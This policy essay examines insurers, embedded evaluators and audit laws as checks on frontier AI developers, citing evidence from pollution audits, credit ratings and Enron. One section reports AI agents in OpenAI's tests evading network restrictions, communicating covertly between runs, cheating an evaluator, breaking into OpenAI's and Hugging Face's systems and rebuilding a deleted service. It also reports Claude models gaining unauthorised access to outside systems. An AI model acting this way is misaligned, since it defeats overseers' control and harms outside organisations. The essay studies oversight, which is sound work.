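*How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), Rappaport's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes insurers that write model rules for strip searches, subsidise training simulators and ride along on patrols. One insurer sent representatives to bars popular with police officers to listen to the gossip. Some pressed departments to dismiss officers, occasionally including the chief. A few towns disbanded their police forces after losing their insurance.

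The interviews show that some insurers tried hard to change police conduct, but not how much misconduct they prevented. Rappaport found large gaps in this oversight. Small towns pay too little in premiums to justify much inspection, and the biggest cities usually insure themselves. Wrongful convictions are especially hard for insurers to deal with because they are rare and expensive, and lawsuits may come many years after the misconduct. Insurers sometimes ignored this risk and sometimes overreacted to a recent large loss. As far as Rappaport could tell, they didn't charge more to departments that failed to record interrogations, although recording helps prevent false confessions.

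*Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark, 2026) offers a rare statistical test from Vallejo, California. Vallejo belonged to a group of local governments that shared their legal costs largely according to payroll, so a department with many lawsuits paid little extra. After unusually large police settlements, Vallejo left the group in July 2018 for cover that tied its costs more closely to its own record. Its yearly contribution more than doubled, and it had to pay the first $2 million of a claim itself.

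Clark used data from 893 other Californian agencies to estimate what would have happened without the change. Vallejo's police had been solving about 34 violent crimes a month before the change. From about eight months after it, they were solving roughly 30 more a month than Clark's estimate. Outside complaints against officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019.

This suggests that pressure from insurance doesn't have to make police less effective. It is weaker evidence about misconduct, which Clark couldn't measure reliably month by month. The city appointed a risk manager at the same time, so the new insurance may not have been the cause.

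### Cyber insurers and the lawyers

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on the record of cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff's wider research with Daniel Woods explains why insurers learned so little from the attacks on which they paid claims.

A hacked company typically calls its insurer's hotline, and the insurer refers it to a lawyer from an approved list. The lawyer then hires the technical investigators, because US courts are more likely to keep their findings confidential if they work for a lawyer. But confidentiality is easy to lose. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a breach affecting about 100 million Americans, partly because the bank had shared the report with many people.

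Some lawyers responded by telling investigators to write no report, or to leave out recommendations for fixing the problem. Without that information, insurers can't work out which precautions prevent attacks or offer well-founded discounts for taking them. An AI developer expecting lawsuits after an accident would get much the same advice from its lawyers.

Cyber insurers have had more success promoting simple precautions. According to Tech Policy Press, their concern about losses helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, standard practice. An underwriter can ask about that in one question, but it takes much more work to find out whether a company has divided up its network sensibly or an AI developer has contained a model properly.

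### Insurers of directors and officers

Directors' liability insurers, which paid for Boeing's settlement, seem to have made even less effort. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and corporate risk managers for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that insurers examined a company's management before selling a policy and charged more if they disliked what they saw, but did almost nothing afterwards to monitor the company or improve how it was run.

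Neither insurers nor the companies they covered had much reason to want more monitoring. A large company usually buys cover in layers from several insurers, so an insurer that pays for monitoring shares the benefit with the others. The managers who choose the policy don't want an insurer second-guessing them, and can switch to another one. Premiums are also so small compared with a large company's revenue that it can easily ignore a surcharge for bad governance.

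Frontier developers are much more like these customers than like a gas station or a small town. They are rich, have expert lawyers and brokers, and would probably split any large policy among many insurers.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors when a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered far too little cover. The government originally promised to pay part of the damage itself. Congress later replaced most of that promise with payments from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065. After an accident at a large reactor, the money would come in this order:

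1. Private insurance pays first. The owner must carry $500 million of liability cover for each site, which it buys from a pool of insurers.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors contribute after the accident. They owe up to about $158 million for each reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion.
3. Liability then stops, apart from a 5% surcharge on the owners' contributions for claims and legal costs. The total is about $16 billion. Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation if that isn't enough, but hasn't promised an amount.

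The policy also covers other companies that might be liable, such as the reactor's builder, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left the area. Owners have never had to make the second-step payments.

Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners would otherwise have to insure against larger accidents or risk losing more of their own money. Estimates of its value vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. The estimates depend heavily on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well.

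Defenders reply that taxpayers have not had to pay victims under the current arrangement, and that owners help to pay for one another's accidents, which few other industries do. They can also argue that bankruptcy would limit what an owner paid anyway. This argument is weaker for large utilities, which could afford far more than $158 million per reactor. The $16 billion may not be enough either, since Japan's government has estimated compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident at about ¥9 trillion, or roughly $60 billion.

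The act has done better at arranging compensation in advance than at rewarding safety. The private insurers inspect plants and can adjust premiums, but an owner's later contribution is the same however safe its reactor is. The owner's strongest financial reason to be careful is probably the risk of losing the reactor. Owners also have reason to worry about one another's plants, which helps explain why the industry set up its own inspections.

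Copying the limit for AI could make developers less careful. Suppose five developers each carried $0.5 billion of private cover and owed up to $3 billion after a disaster caused by any of them. In the invented early-release example, the firm could lose at most $3.5 billion through its premium and contribution, instead of the $100 billion it owns. It would give up the $3 billion gain from releasing early only if doing so raised the risk of disaster by more than 86 percentage points, compared with 3 points under ordinary liability. A disaster might still destroy the firm's business, as a nuclear disaster would destroy a reactor, but the law would remove most of the threat from lawsuits.

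### Two readings of the record

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the case for regulation by insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They compare insurers to regulators, because insurers decide which precautions are worthwhile, and to courts, because insurers investigate the causes of harm afterwards. Insurers also collect data across many customers.

Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz answered in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that they doubt insurers do this often or well, citing underpriced cover, box-ticking and a failure to cooperate on prevention. Trout notes that nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm, only how often, by how much and under what conditions.

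The Texas and Michigan studies are the best evidence for the optimists, but in both cases a law created the demand for cover. The insurers and bond sellers seem to have worked mainly by setting prices and turning customers away, and to have supervised customers less closely than Ben-Shahar and Logue's comparison suggests. The police insurers supervised their customers more closely, but the evidence of results is weaker. Abraham and Schwarcz seem closer to the truth about large companies that choose their own liability cover, as frontier developers currently do.

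### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Insurers seem to have reduced harm when several of the following conditions held together.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | Frontier AI at present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company can't easily operate without cover | Texas drillers, Michigan gas stations | Large cities that insure themselves | No |
| Insurers can check safety cheaply | Boilers, tanks, cars | Computer networks, directors' conduct | Partly, because models are easy to test but insurers lack access |
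| Losses are frequent enough to correct a wrong price | Tanks, cars | Wrongful convictions, reactor accidents | Only for everyday failures |
| Insurers learn what caused an accident | Boilers, cars | Many cyberattacks | Not reliably |
| The cover is large compared with the harm | Most tank leaks | The worst reactor accidents | Only for everyday failures |
| The customer can't easily reject the insurer's terms | Small drillers, some towns | Large companies buying directors' cover | No |

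Lawmakers could fill some of these gaps with an insurance mandate, which would make it harder for developers to go without cover or reject an insurer's terms, and could give insurers access to unreleased models and incident reports. A mandate would also need liability behind it, because an insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to ask for safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy paper, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability.

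No law can give insurers a useful history of catastrophes, so they would have to rely on tests and near misses, as car insurers partly do when they crash new models. Paying for the harm is even harder. The Texas rule worked partly by moving wells from companies that couldn't afford to plug them to larger ones that could. A mandate might likewise push the weakest AI developers out of the market, but even the largest remaining ones couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

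## Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

Insurers, directors and investors need someone to tell them how dangerous a model is. The developer's staff know most about it, but they work for the company that wants to release it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. That would give evaluators far more information than they have had, but they would still have no authority over a release.

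### Testing, auditing and certifying

An evaluator tests a model to answer a narrow question, such as whether it can help somebody write a working cyberattack. An auditor also examines the company, checking whether its safety claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. A certifier goes further and formally confirms that a company or model meets a standard. The company usually relies on the certificate for something, such as a contract or a defence in court.

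Most outside work on frontier models has been testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. They propose frontier AI audits, in which an outside party with secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and compares the developer's practices with relevant standards. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, AI evaluation organisations that would probably carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

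### How a frontier AI audit would work

The auditor and the developer would first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors as a group to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors could widen the inquiry if they found something worrying.

Proponents of auditing the whole company argue that a correct finding about one product can still mislead. A developer's main chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a more dangerous model with fewer safeguards. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test. Or the product may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are not, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without safeguards.

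The auditor would need access to versions of the model without safeguards, records of how the company uses its computing power, incident reports and notes of decisions. The auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, attack its safeguards and ask staff whether decisions follow the written policy. The company should not see the auditor's private tests, since it could train the model to pass them. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

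The developer could correct factual errors in a draft before the auditor finished the report. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would then receive the full text. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it was fair. Sending the full text to the board matters most for release decisions, because directors would no longer depend on management's account of the risks.

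An audit would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true. The audit report would name the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it, and a significant change to any of these would trigger a review. Experts don't yet agree on how large a change should count as significant. Auditors might look at governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it happened, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically.

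Brundage and colleagues designed all this mainly for models whose weights stay private. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so only an audit before publication would help.

### Four assurance levels

An assurance level tells readers how much the auditor verified and how much it took on the company's word. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they still take on trust |
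| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, with a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, including the models' inner workings, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
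| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They recommended level 1 for frontier developers and level 2, before long, for the most advanced. Level 3 looked very difficult to them and level 4 impossible with the tools then available. They thought level 3 might become achievable in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon, but they were unsure. The main difficulty is proving that the evidence is complete. An auditor can read every document the company supplies and still not know about a secret training run or an employee who carried the weights out on a USB stick.

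Cost is not much of an obstacle. An audit at $5 million a year would cost less than 0.2% of the $3 billion that the firm in the invented example gained from an early release. Developers have more reason to worry about leaks of their secrets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys and later probed its systems in 2026. It believes they reached no sensitive information, and the key gave access only to public models. But an evaluator that knows the secrets of several developers is an attractive target.

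### What evaluators received before the promises

METR's reviews of the reports Anthropic writes about its own models are among the best-documented cases. For a 2025 review, METR read the full version of a report on sabotage by AI models and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Brundage and colleagues count this work among the first level 1 audits.

METR reviewed another such report in March 2026, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and again saw the full text. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research. For that review, Anthropic gave METR five passages removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised both reports after METR reviewed them, and each time METR published one review of the original and another that took account of the revisions (METR (2026) on Opus 4.6; METR (2026)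 on the later report). The March review could not have changed the launch of Opus 4.6, because customers were already using the model.

METR also ran a larger study that spring with the cooperation of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, one METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that an AI model could exploit.

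### The September promises

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" as a first step towards slowing the industry down. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

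Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job, that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR can hire more people, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In defence of the plan, Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision also began with the banks' agreement and became legally binding only later.

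### What Anthropic has done since

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive information.

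METR's first big assessment began on 12 August, before the promise, and ran until 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR accepted no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment resembles a level 2 audit in time and access, but METR studied the speed of progress, not Anthropic's safety practices as a whole.

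Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is to slow the race. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust but can't check the reasoning.

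*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this kind of secrecy is a serious problem. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, so calling the work an audit may suggest more certainty than anyone has. While researchers are still working out how to measure the danger, they need to see one another's evidence, and a private judgement by one trusted evaluator doesn't help them much.

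In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's access revealed a less definite private version that outsiders could not have known about, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, and a figure above two was considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

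In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it could matter for a release, because developers attach safeguards to thresholds. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed, which is about the usual gap between major releases.

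### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a more limited scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

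Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for the fourth evaluator in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee.

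Apollo Research has similar terms with OpenAI. According to statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's warning could therefore stay private, although Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

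Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators and deserves some credit for starting. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, which should make it clearer whether OpenAI has broken its promise or is moving toward keeping it.

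### Whether a finding has changed a release

The best evidence that outside evaluators affect releases comes from government testing. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models, and that the developers fixed them before launch. OpenAI has also written that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. These findings led to better safeguards, which may be all that was needed. But no outside evaluator's finding is publicly known to have made a frontier developer postpone or cancel a launch against its wishes.

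The invented example helps explain why such cases may be rare. In it, the firm delays release only if it believes that releasing early adds more than 3% to the risk of disaster. Suppose managers put this added risk at 0.1%, and an auditor convinces them that it is 1%. They would still release the model, even though they now think the added risk is ten times as high. The finding would delay the release only if it reached someone who would wait at 1% and had the power to insist. Sending unredacted findings to a board committee could therefore be more likely to delay a release than publishing a summary.

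### What an auditor could have seen at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI at one point rebuilt the service the agents had been using and deleted their messages, but the agents set up a replacement within days of the tests restarting.

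Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an evaluator testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Most level 1 audits would therefore have missed it. A level 2 auditor sees samples of logs and interviews staff, and so would have caught it only by choosing the right logs or talking to an engineer who mentioned the traffic.

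After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident had appeared in just one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of them, and one who read 10,000 would have had about a 25% chance. A targeted search works much better, but Anthropic made its search only after learning what had happened at OpenAI.

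A level 3 auditor, with continuous monitoring, would probably have been able to see the May traffic. OpenAI's engineers could see it too, but they didn't understand what it meant. An outside auditor might have done better because their whole job would be to question such things, and they would have no training deadline to meet. An auditor who worked at several developers might also have recognised a pattern they had seen at another one. Neither advantage is certain, and the agents' behaviour was new to everybody.

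An auditor would have found it harder to stop the tests than to notice the problem, because even at the highest assurance levels auditors can examine a company's activities but can't halt them. In May an auditor could have asked managers to pause the tests and, if they refused, gone to the board's safety committee. The committee can halt a release, but its authority over internal tests is less clear. Even so, two months of warning might have allowed OpenAI to contain the agents before they reached another company.

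The auditor might not have been able to warn the public, because terms like Transluce's would let OpenAI forbid it to publish results about models that were still internal. Hugging Face would then have depended on OpenAI, or on the committee, to pass on the warning. A future agreement could fix this by letting evaluators alert any outside organisation under attack by a model.

### Audit laws and bills

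So far developers have let evaluators in by choice. Laws and bills in the United States would require some outside checks or reward companies for accepting them. The EU relies partly on a voluntary code, which developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act.

| Measure | Status | Outside check | Effect of an adverse finding on a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | No direct delay; it may affect later releases |
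| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Licensed verifiers audit the largest developers' risk management | Delay only if the developer or federal overseers act on it |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | The state may approve up to five verifiers | No delay, but the company may lack a useful defence in court |
| California SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Developers could choose to meet an accredited private body's standards | No delay, but the developer would have gone without a liability shield |
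| EU code of practice | In use | Outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | Possible delay, decided first by the developer |

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If an auditor found in December that a developer had ignored its safety framework when it released a model in March, the finding would come too late to affect that release, but it could make managers more careful with the next one.

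The other American measures in the table rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers against safety outcomes. As Weil describes the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would report to federal overseers, so a bad report would at least reach someone in government. In Connecticut, a certificate would help a company in court but not protect it completely. California's bill would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits over harm. A developer might have delayed a release to get that protection if it were valuable enough, but the law would not have stopped a developer from releasing without certification. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs.

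Developers that sign the EU code promise to have qualified outsiders test a model that could pose large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer looks for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Signatories also promise not to release a model unless they judge the risk acceptable. An adverse finding should weigh on that judgement, but the evaluator can't veto the release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, so a finding that reached the Commission could have more force than the code alone gives it.

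### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea behind IVOs under the name "regulatory markets". The government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a similar system that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

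Like other supporters of private checks, they doubt that officials know enough to write detailed rules that will last. A private verifier can hire specialists more easily and change its tests when the models change. If lawmakers specify the outcome but not the method, they don't have to predict which safeguards will work on next year's models.

Weil objects that somebody has to make sure the verifiers do their job, especially when developers choose and pay them. A government that could check the verifiers' technical judgements would need much of the expertise they were supposed to supply. This is a good objection but perhaps not a fatal one, because repeating part of the work of five verifiers should take fewer experts than examining every frontier model. Officials could also concentrate on the verifiers that never find anything wrong.

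Deciding what outcome the government should set may be harder. A verifier can count how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but may have nothing to count for a catastrophe until it happens. Cotra's point about unsettled methods also applies to a licensed verifier as much as to METR. The government would probably have to set standards for tests and safeguards instead, and these can go out of date like any other rule.

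Requiring developers to get an IVO's certificate before launch would give verifiers the power over releases that evaluators lack today, but none of these American measures seems to go that far. Such a requirement would also let one cautious or mistaken verifier delay a useful model, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

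## What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors

Most proposals for licensed verifiers would let an AI developer choose and pay the body that certifies it. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is normal in almost every industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market in which audited companies did not hire their auditors directly. Auditee-pays gives auditors a reason to please the companies they examine, and researchers have looked for resulting damage in pollution control, bond ratings, company accounts and factory inspections.

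### How payment affects a report

A company can drop an auditor who reports problems and hire one with a reputation for being more lenient. Auditors know this, so they have an incentive to go easy on clients even if nobody offers a bribe. Companies that only want a passing report also tend to choose the cheapest auditor, which rewards auditors for skipping work.

The threat of losing a licence should discourage auditors from writing lenient reports, but its strength depends on how many clients they have. Suppose an auditor's clients are all worth the same to it, and an honest but unfavourable report always loses it the client. A lenient report keeps the client unless an inspector finds out and revokes the auditor's licence, which loses it every client. With n clients, the auditor expects to lose less by being lenient whenever the chance of discovery is below 1/n. That threshold is 5% for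 an auditor with twenty clients and 25% for an auditor with four. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor that works only for them will have few clients, and an inspector would have to catch a large share of its lenient reports to keep it honest.

Auditors who mean to be honest can still favour their clients. In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, published by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes an experiment in which auditors imagined that they worked for the seller in a made-up deal. This was enough to shift their judgements in the seller's favour. In another experiment, researchers tried to reduce the bias by making auditors explain their reasoning to a panel, but the bias grew.

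An accurate report can also mislead if the auditor answers a narrow question and the company advertises the result as the answer to a broader one. Carbon-credit auditors say they check only whether a project followed the approved method, while sellers tell buyers that the audit guarantees real cuts in emissions. A sound audit of a single chatbot could mislead in the same way.

### The Gujarat experiment

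Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor for filing false reports.

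Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile mill would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to randomly assign half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
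| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | None | 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate |

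Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reports with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from their boilers. Re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

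In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. It was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell by nearly half, because a few extremely dirty plants had raised the average under the old rules.

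The worst polluters made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off their power. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution where plants expected the board to act on them. This suggests that better audits of AI will change few releases unless somebody can penalize companies for bad results.

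The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and re-checks all began together. Pay for accuracy started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules then rose sharply. This suggests that the accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without it to compare. They think the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings, and without random assignment, a lenient reputation would still win them customers.

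Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. By 2019 it still had not introduced on-site re-checks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), so its system was weaker than the one in the experiment. The report also says that two other states that had studied the idea had not changed their rules.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors, although they also mention audits that a project's owner assigns. The ministry was still selecting an agency to run the scheme on 30 December 2025, according to a ministry notice.

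### Rating agencies and competition

Credit rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. By the early 1970s, Moody's had switched to charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bonds rated by both agencies in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). They found that Moody's ratings were higher until Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose to match.

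Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to improve the service. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, a 2011 study of the growth of a third credit rating agency, Fitch. Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less accurately. Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues disputed the result in 2015, arguing that differences between industries explained both Fitch's growth and the higher ratings. The evidence that competition caused the harm is therefore weaker than the evidence about who pays.

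Ratings failed most badly on mortgage securities. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of those that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that grade. This was partly due to poor models, because the agencies had not expected house prices to fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study which found that, at one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the customer-facing staff whose ratings the agency sold.

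### Enron's auditor and the inspectors who followed

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron over its risky accounting. They kept Enron as a client, noting that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed one of its own accounting experts from Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

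Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002 after being convicted of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Andersen had thousands of clients and worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so by the 1/n rule no single client was worth the risk to the firm. But the partners who ran the Enron audit had far more at stake in keeping that client than the firm did. An AI auditor could have the same problem if it let the team assigned to a developer make the final judgement alone.

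Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which licenses auditors of listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so studies of the board indicate what inspection can do under that arrangement.

Some foreign governments, including China's, refused to let the board's inspectors in, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux to compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. His 2016 study found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the accounts more. Neither study used random assignment, but both are consistent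 with inspections improving audits.

Inspection has not solved the problem. The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, though the rate for all audits is probably lower because the board deliberately picks many risky ones. An auditor can also try to learn in advance what inspectors will examine. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, paid $50 million to settle charges that it had, among other things, used leaked lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect.

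### Factories, implants and carbon credits

Brands often require their suppliers' factories to pass an audit of working conditions. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring global supply chains*, published in 2016. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, though part of this gap may exist because buyers choose to pay for audits of factories they already distrust. Auditors also reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, while more experienced and better trained teams found more.

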